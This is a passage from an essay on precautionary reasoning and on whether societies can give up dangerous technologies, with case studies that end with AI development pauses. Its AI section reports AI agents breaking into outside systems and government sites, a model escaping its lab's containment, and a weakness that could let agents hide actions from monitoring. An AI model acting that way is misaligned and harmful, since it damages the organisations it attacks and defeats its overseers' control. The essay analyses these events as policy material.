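Hirschman accepted that reforms sometimes backfire. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture based on the book's first chapter, Hirschman (1988) argued that this happens much less often than people claim, because a side effect usually cancels only part of the benefit. Seat belts may cause a few accidents by making some drivers careless, but they are very unlikely to increase total deaths.

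The same reasoning applies to bans. Suppose that a ban leaves a fraction $u$ of the dangerous work going on in secret, and that secret work is $m$ times as dangerous as open work. The ban makes things worse only if

$$u \times m > 1$$

If a tenth of the work continues after a ban, that work has to be more than ten times as dangerous as before for the ban to increase the total danger. That is possible, especially if the ban also stops work on defences, but Kurzweil needed to show that it would happen.

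Hirschman also noticed that the idea of unintended consequences originally made social thinkers less certain about the future, whereas people who argue the perversity thesis claim to know that a reform will achieve the exact opposite of its aim. A critic who tells Joy that nobody can predict the effects of nanotechnology, and then predicts the effects of banning it, does the same thing. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) observes that both left and right use Hirschman's three arguments, sometimes with evidence but often without.

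This also counts against Joy, who offered antibiotic resistance as an example of a technology harming its users. A patient with a resistant infection is roughly where patients were before penicillin, so resistance has taken away some of the benefit of antibiotics but has not left people worse off than they would be without antibiotics.

Hirschman thought that policies seldom backfire badly because governments make them in small, repeated steps and can correct mistakes along the way. The same is true of most inventions, but correction is impossible after a disaster that leaves nobody to make it.

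### Clarke's dilemma

Under a precautionary principle, governments should act against possible harm before they have proof of it. In 2005 the philosopher Steve Clarke argued that such principles face a dilemma and so cannot justify restrictions on future technologies. He developed the argument in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle* (Clarke, 2009).

Clarke's example of a weak precautionary principle comes from the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Clarke accepted this principle, but he thought it amounted to ordinary cost-benefit analysis done properly, weighing each option's probable costs against its probable benefits. The principle does not by itself require any restrictions.

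Strong precautionary principles treat unknown consequences as a reason for restraint. A European conference on the seas adopted one in 1994, under which "even a small amount of doubt" about an activity's safety is sufficient to stop it if the worst case is serious enough. Clarke objects that restraint can have a terrible worst case too, so the principle forbids both acting and not acting.

He drew on the philosopher Neil Manson, who compared strong principles to Pascal's wager, as More had done with Joy's reasoning. The wager ignores the possibility of a god who punishes people for believing in order to be rewarded. In Manson's practical example, cutting American emissions sharply to limit climate change might cause a depression, then chaos, then a dictatorship. That is far-fetched, but a strong principle requires only a small amount of doubt to apply.

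The law professor Cass Sunstein made the same complaint in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), calling the strong principle "literally paralyzing" because every course, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Strict testing of a new drug, for example, protects people from side effects, but patients whom the drug could have saved die in the meantime.

Grey goo shows how the contradiction arises. IEET's *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology* interprets a strict precautionary principle as prohibiting research that could lead to a free-living replicator. But without that research, people might have no defence if somebody else built one, so the same principle also forbids banning the research.

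Clarke thought people overlook the contradiction because they apply the principle to one proposal at a time. They also judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and an engineered plague is easier to picture than the unknown patients who will die because a drug was never invented.

Caution often looks like common sense. Clarke discussed a hiker who refuses to drink from a stream because a dead reindeer might be lying in it further up. The hiker seems to consider only the danger of drinking, but Clarke suggested that he may also be unconsciously weighing the danger of not drinking. He would certainly drink if he were dying of thirst.

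### Is there anything in between?

Defenders of precaution have answered both halves of the dilemma, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* collects several of their answers. Alan Randall objects that most strong principles apply only to severe threats for which there is some evidence. Manson's dictatorship would not meet that condition. Randall also objects that the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal.

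This avoids the contradiction, but somebody must then decide how much evidence is enough. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that a demanding standard would stop the principle from applying when people know little, which is when it is meant to apply.

Daniel Steel defends the weak principles, arguing that they rule out any decision method that leads to inaction whenever the science is uncertain, such as a cost-benefit analysis that requires numerical probabilities. Companies and governments have often used missing proof as an excuse for inaction. Regulators were slow to act on asbestos while its link to lung disease was unproven, and many people breathed it in the meantime. A weak principle removes that excuse, but it doesn't by itself justify a restriction.

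### Jonas and the prophecy of doom

In a 1979 book translated as *The Imperative of Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when harm could be irreversible, people should pay "greater heed" to a prophecy of doom than to a prophecy of bliss. Like Hirschman, he reasoned from whether mistakes can be corrected, but he reached the opposite conclusion. Evolution works through countless small experiments and can continue even if most of them fail, but modern technology takes a few enormous steps, and people may not get a second try. Jonas also held that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence for an improvement, however attractive, because people can live without the improvement.

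Turner and Hartzell complain that he never said how much greater the heed should be. Other critics fear that people who habitually discount good news will form false beliefs. One reply is that the rule is for regulators, whose job is to prevent harm, and that scientists can still weigh evidence evenly.

A more serious difficulty is that Jonas's rule favours restraint only if the worst prophecies are about technology, and opponents of restraint can prophesy doom too. More had already called ageing a serial extinction, and somebody could add that an unarmed society would fall to a ruthless one.

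### Gardiner's conditions

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to specify when people should base decisions on the worst case. He started from maximin, a rule for choosing when nobody knows the probabilities of the outcomes. Someone following the rule compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Used everywhere, maximin is absurd. Suppose that one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, depending on circumstances. Maximin selects the first option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner, borrowing from the political philosopher John Rawls, therefore limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

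- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- People care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that people cannot accept.
- The threats are realistic.

These conditions distinguish Joy's cases fairly well. People would lose very little from a ban on building free-living replicators, since a nanofactory could do the same work. But the ban may not meet the fourth condition, because nobody knows whether such replicators are possible. A ban on genetic engineering fails the second condition, because patients care a great deal about the medicines they would lose. People disagree about whether a halt to advanced AI would meet either condition, so the rule cannot settle whether to halt it.

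Clarke conceded that Gardiner's version avoids the contradiction but objected that it covers far fewer cases than most advocates of strong precaution want. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that any single rule captures what careful people do, citing the varied practices of navigators as a counterexample. The first condition is also open to question, because *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that people may give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities.

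Nor is it always obvious which option is the cautious one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a dying lake that an iron compound might save. Experts disagree about whether the compound works, and it would harm animals that drink the water. The scores show how bad each result would be:

| | The compound works | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the compound | −5 | −5 | −17 |
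| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Two cautious rules lead to opposite choices here. Under maximin, people should do nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12 rather than −17. Under the other rule, people should minimise the most they could later regret. Doing nothing could leave them 7 points worse off than the better choice, while adding the compound could leave them only 5 points worse off, so they should add it.

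### Sunstein and the price of waiting

After calling the strong principle paralyzing, Sunstein (2006) still defended precautions against catastrophic worst cases in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*. One of his reasons was that people underrate the expected loss from enormous disasters. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but it is easy to treat as zero. He also thought politicians delay too long when the burdens of precaution come now and the benefits come much later. Sometimes, too, nobody can put a probability on the danger.

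In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) asked what makes a harm irreversible. He observed that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only forward. If a company delays drilling for oil by five years, nobody can have the oil in those five years. Restraint therefore causes irreversible losses too, so irreversibility in this sense does not favour it. Sunstein thought environmentalists use the word in two more useful senses. They may mean that a loss is different in kind from anything people could get in exchange, such as the extinction of a species. Or they may mean that it is worth paying to keep a choice open until more is known, as an investor might pay for the right to buy shares later.

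This second sense gives the best version of the argument from ignorance, because it says what people gain by waiting. Suppose that a technology has a probability $p$ of causing a disaster with loss $L$. Delay costs $c$, and if the technology is dangerous, there is a probability $q$ that people discover this during the delay and cancel it. Otherwise they go ahead. Waiting is then worthwhile if

$$c < p \times q \times L$$

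If there is a 1 percent chance of losing 10,000 and a delay has an even chance of revealing the danger, people should accept the delay if it loses them no more than 50. If they can learn about the danger only by using the technology, $q$ is zero and the delay gains them nothing. Collingridge described this problem, and the small, correctable projects he favoured are often more useful than a complete halt. Dertouzos wanted to "wait to find out" whether intelligent machines were dangerous while research went on. That is good advice if the research reveals the danger before causing the harm.

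### A hundred rounds

Small risks become large if people take them often enough. Suppose that each new generation of a technology carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster from which nobody can recover, and that the chances are independent. Over 100 generations, the probability of at least one disaster is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Someone who considers each generation separately might accept every one of these risks and still face worse than even odds overall. This is a strong reason to consider the whole course of development, not just the next step.

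The result depends on the assumptions, however. If a single unknown fact decides whether all the generations are deadly or all are harmless, the total risk is only 1 percent. If people learn enough from each generation to cut the risk of the next by a twentieth, the total stays below about 18 percent, however many generations follow.

Restraint can carry risks too. A society without the technology might have a 1 percent chance in each round of some other irrecoverable disaster, such as a natural epidemic that the technology would have stopped. Over 100 rounds, the chance of such a disaster also rises to 63 percent. Repetition increases both risks equally, so it gives no reason to prefer either course. If the dangers really are equal, the technology's everyday benefits are a reason to go ahead.

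The case for restraint therefore needs evidence that the technology is the larger risk. If the risk from restraint is 0.5 percent in each round, the total risk falls to 39 percent and restraint is much safer. At 2 percent, the total is 87 percent and restraint is much more dangerous. Joy cited John Leslie's estimate of the risk of human extinction but did not estimate the risk after relinquishment.

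## Whether societies can decline to build a technology

Even if Joy had shown that relinquishment was safer, people would still have had to carry it out. Max More thought they never would. Joy believed they could because the United States had already stopped developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same.

### A weapon that one side gave up

President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 that the country would renounce biological weapons, and the country then destroyed its stocks. According to Joy, the United States gave up these weapons because they took enormous effort to create but rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them, so American research would have created new threats to Americans. The same reasoning applies to anything that is hard to invent and easy to copy, which is why Joy hoped to extend it to genetics, nanotechnology and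 robotics.

The United States gave up little, however. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and many officers doubted the military value of germs, which drift with the wind and take days to work. No company was making money from them either.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three custodians and broke it from the start. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug enterprise. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the Soviet programme, on weapons that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992, after the Soviet Union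 had collapsed and a senior scientist had defected.

Rivals can hold back for years if each can see what the other is doing, but the convention has no inspectors. Other countries couldn't confirm that the Soviet Union was cheating, and the Soviet Union couldn't confirm that the United States was complying. Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat and later moved to America, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had only hidden their programme better.

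Joy expected verification to be difficult, in proportion to how hard it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. In 1945, by contrast, people could separate military from commercial nuclear work fairly well and could detect a bomb test from a distance.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which Joy also cited, supports him. Its inspectors can count shells and drums of nerve agent, and by July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. But Syria had not declared everything, and it used sarin again in 2017. Governments also spent years negotiating inspections for biological weapons, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the inspections would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets. Joy's plan would need far more inspections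 than that draft did, in industries that have many more secrets to protect.

The Biological Weapons Convention is still worth having. Nearly every country has joined, and no government admits to having the weapons, so anyone who makes them has to hide the work from suppliers, scientists and allies. But it is a poor model for Joy's purposes, because the most dangerous violation lasted almost 20 years and ended for reasons that had little to do with the treaty.

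### The 4,000 reactors

Brown and Duguid looked for examples of restraint without a treaty, and nuclear power was one of their main ones. They wrote that experts were still predicting in 1974 that the United States would have some 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, when it actually had about 100. They attributed the shortfall to forces the forecasters had ignored, including unforeseen technical problems, cost, protest, regulation and the interests of coal and gas producers. They noted that social forces had also encouraged nuclear power, since many countries built reactors mainly because other countries had them.

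Cancelled plants account for very little of the shortfall. American utilities ordered about 250 reactors and finished roughly 130, so about 120 of the 3,900 missing plants were cancelled and the rest were never ordered. The forecast of 4,000 plants was also very high for its time, since the Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000. At one gigawatt each, 4,000 plants would have had about five times the generating capacity of the whole country in 2000.

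Forecasters had assumed that demand would keep growing as it had before the oil crisis of 1973, by about 7 percent a year. Over the 26 years to 2000, that would have multiplied demand by

$$1.07^{26} \approx 5.8$$

Electricity demand doubled, but American utilities had ordered more plants than that growth required. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. People often blame the industry's decline on the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, but utilities had already stopped ordering reactors by then.

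High costs explain much of the rest of nuclear power's decline. Reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times their original estimates. Regulators caused part of the increase by demanding changes to half-built plants, especially after the accident. But Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT found in 2020 that more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from expenses other than standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules were only part of the reason.

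The effect of protest is the hardest of the three to measure, because protesters pressed for some of the rules that raised costs. Protest clearly decided a few cases. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never sold any electricity, because local authorities refused to help plan an evacuation and the state agreed with the owner to close it. But even without any protest, the United States would have fallen thousands of plants short of the forecast.

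Brown and Duguid could fairly reply that customers and investors are part of society too. But market pressure that stops a technology when it loses money does little to stop one that makes money.

Other countries did make a choice. Austria had finished its first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf, when voters decided in November 1978, by 50.5 to 49.5 percent, not to switch it on, and it has never run. Italy voted against nuclear power after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. France built 58 reactors despite large protests, using standard designs and a single state-owned utility. So a society can refuse a technology even after paying for it, but it can also reverse that refusal, as Belgium did in 2025 when it repealed its law on closing reactors.

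### Modified crops after the revolt

Genetically modified food seemed to be Brown and Duguid's best example, because people were restraining it as they wrote. Protesters in India were attacking seed companies, Europeans were opposing it through courts and regulators, and American farmers were uprooting crops they feared nobody would buy. One supporter of the industry told The New York Times, "Food Biotech is dead."

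The use of genetically modified crops was already growing at that time. Farmers planted 44 million hectares of them in 2000, 53 million in 2001 and about 210 million in 2024. More than nine tenths of the maize, soybeans and cotton in the United States are now modified. The supporter Brown and Duguid quoted was extrapolating from a bad year, though they had warned against extrapolating from a technology's recent past.

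The revolt had lasting effects in some places. The European Union lets farmers grow only one modified crop, a maize planted mainly in Spain. In 2015 it allowed member countries to ban farmers from growing even approved crops, and more than half did so in all or part of their territory. Yet Europe still uses modified crops, importing tens of millions of tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year for its farm animals, most of it modified. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to relax the rules for many plants made by newer gene-editing methods.

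Restraint was stronger where shoppers could see what they were buying. Most modified maize and soya becomes animal feed, fuel or oil, so few people decide whether to eat it, whereas wheat goes into bread. Monsanto gave up its modified wheat in 2004 after North American farmers worried that foreign customers would refuse the whole harvest.

One modified crop never reached the market. In the 1990s an American seed company and the Department of Agriculture patented a way to make plants whose seeds would not grow, so that farmers would have to buy new seed every year. Critics called it the Terminator. Monsanto promised in 1999 not to sell it, and in 2000 the members of the UN's biodiversity convention advised governments not to approve field trials. This is a case of relinquishment, but a strange one for Joy's purposes, because the sterile seeds were themselves a safeguard. They limited self-replication,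 as Kurzweil recommended, and would have made it harder for modified genes to spread. The public rejected them because they also gave companies power over farmers.

### Biologists who stopped before anyone was hurt

Scientists have occasionally halted their own work before it harmed anyone. In July 1974, eleven American researchers led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material joined from different organisms. They worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes for a toxin or from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

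The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the danger. Riskier experiments would require sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the most dangerous would remain on hold. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for anyone it funded, then relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

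Asilomar therefore supports Kurzweil's position more than Joy's. The biologists paused briefly to work out safeguards and gave up very little permanently. They also had advantages that are hard to reproduce. The field was small, most of its members knew one another, and public bodies funded the work and could stop. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit the method, did not exist until 1976. Berg wrote in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, it is too late for this kind of agreement.

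A more recent halt concerns mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins in living things consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It could live on the few nutrients that have no handedness, and might spread through soil, animals and people with little to stop it.

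In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in Science that nobody should create mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe, and that funders should refuse to pay for the attempt. Some of the scientists had worked towards creating a mirror cell, which the group thought was at least ten years away. Their proposal would preserve most of the expected benefits, because chemists can make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs, without making an organism. The proposal therefore comes close to meeting Gardiner's condition that people should have little to gain beyond what the cautious option gives them.

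Discussion since then has mainly been about where research should stop. At conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists considered whether to stop well short of a living cell. A mirror ribosome, which makes mirror proteins, would help drug makers but would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror bacterium. Nobody is known to have made such a bacterium by the end of 2026, but nobody expected one so soon, so the restraint hasn't really been tested yet.

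### Promises to pause AI

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published the first widely publicised call to pause AI development. Its letter asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory is known to have stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

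Anthropic made a more specific promise later that year, adopting a policy to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It weakened the policy in February 2026, when Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In the payoff table for two developers, this amounts to one developer promising to slow down only when the other is too far behind to take advantage.

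Then companies began to pause, after their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI halted part of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety. It paused again in September, for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. At the end of that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

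Withholding a model from release is a weaker restraint than not building it, because an unreleased model can still cause harm. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face had never been offered for sale.

The September pause was short. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the escape that had prompted the pause, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI blocked internet access, had teams of agents look for ways out, and fixed the flaws they found. Three weeks later, outside evaluators disclosed that a review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the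 repairs.

### What the companies agreed to

For a few weeks in the autumn, a joint slowdown looked possible. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for one in an essay, and within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Under the accord, each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check the controls, hires an outside auditor, and has a board committee oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super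 Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may be useful, since outside audits could catch a careless laboratory, but none of the signatories agreed to build anything more slowly.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would begin training its next model in January instead of November, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people want. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He wanted to slow AI development only enough to steer it. He called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", because in his view authoritarian states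 must not get there first, the benefits are great and he believes that safe AI is possible.

Six weeks is a substantial sacrifice if rivals are about three months behind, since it uses up half the lead. It is less impressive beside the speed of the work. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by METR that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all work had stopped for six weeks, a year at that speed would still produce about 1.8 times as much progress as the year before:

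$$2 \times \frac{52 - 6}{52} \approx 1.8$$

Smaller research projects continued and would recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, though Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers off improving its models' abilities and onto safety and security.

Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that its products kept arriving on schedule. The best evidence that the delay was real, also in that piece, is that Anthropic had already mentioned it in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would have carried legal risk. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. The shares rose almost 16 percent on the day of the announcement, although an index was adding them that day, which forced some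 funds to buy.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a more basic objection to Anthropic's strategy. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will push its rivals to copy them. But staying in the lead also pushes rivals to build faster, and that is a bad exchange if even the best practices are inadequate.

### Why one company is not enough

In a report summarised by Fudan University, one laboratory argued that any laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without making anyone much safer. It said a useful pause would require well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop together, and some way to verify that they had.

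OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which appeared a few hours after Amodei's essay, proposes limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities and raising the limits as safety methods improve. OpenAI wrote that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that without shared standards a laboratory that slows down can't know whether the others are doing the same. Alibek described the same difficulty among governments.

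The proposal does little to solve this problem. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it and what would happen to any that did not. OpenAI suggests measuring ability partly by how well a model predicts the next word, but its chief scientist admits that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories.

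Amodei wants a law instead. It would let public agencies or licensed testers block a dangerous model, and it would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. A law would also remove a legal obstacle, because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, does not think the industry needs to slow down. In early December both plans were still proposals, and neither would stop AI development.

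### What the lasting refusals have in common

The table compares the cases on four features that might explain why some refusals last.

| Technology | Commercial value | Who has to hold back | Can outsiders check? | Harm people had seen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | None | Every government | Hardly | Little | The US stopped, the Soviet Union cheated |
| Nuclear power | High where it is cheap to build | Each country for itself | Easily | A few major accidents | Firm refusal in Austria, reversal in Belgium |
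| Modified crops | High | Each country for itself | Fairly easily | No established harm to health | Nearly five times the area of 2000, little of it in Europe |
| Sterile seeds | Moderate | A few seed companies | Easily | None | Never sold |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Low | Laboratories in one young field | Through their funders | None | Seven months' pause, then safety rules |
| Mirror bacteria | Low | A small number of laboratories | Fairly well, while scientists publish | None | Not yet possible |
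| Advanced AI | Very high | A few companies, in at least two countries | Not at present | Break-ins by AI agents | Pauses of days or weeks |

Low commercial value is the factor most consistently associated with restraint. It made stopping easy for American generals and for biologists in 1974, and it now does the same for people who might build mirror bacteria. The sterile seeds had some value to their owners, but the anger they caused threatened sales of other, much more valuable seeds.

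Visible harm matters less than one might expect, although Chernobyl did influence the Italian vote. Berg and his colleagues stopped before anyone was hurt, and Europeans refused crops that had not been shown to make anyone ill. OpenAI, by contrast, resumed training within two weeks of an escape that newspapers around the world had reported.

Verification becomes important when breaking the rule is worth a lot. Suppose somebody would gain $G$ by breaking a ban, has a chance $\pi$ of being caught, and would then lose $F$. Breaking it does not pay if

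$$\pi F > G$$

If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain to deter violations. Such a penalty is practical when the gain is small. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share sale in November, so a fine large enough to deter a company like that might be more than it could pay.

The number of actors matters mainly when a single violation would undo everybody else's restraint. If each actor has a 95 percent chance of keeping an agreement, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is 81 percent for four actors and less than 1 percent for a hundred. Austria, by contrast, could avoid having a reactor on its own soil whatever France did, just as most of Europe can keep its fields free of genetically modified crops while Brazil plants them. Refusing to make mirror bacteria does not protect a country if another country releases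 them, and the same is true of refusing to build an AI system that could escape its developer's control.

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of these features reliably, and the list leaves out technologies that people abandoned so early that nobody remembers them. It does show that AI is a hard case, because its commercial value is the highest in the table and restraint by one country or company does not protect anyone from the others. However, only a few companies can build the most advanced models, and they need huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could count the chips and measure the electricity, which would make these data centres easier to check than vaccine tanks, but no agreement yet gives inspectors the right to enter them.
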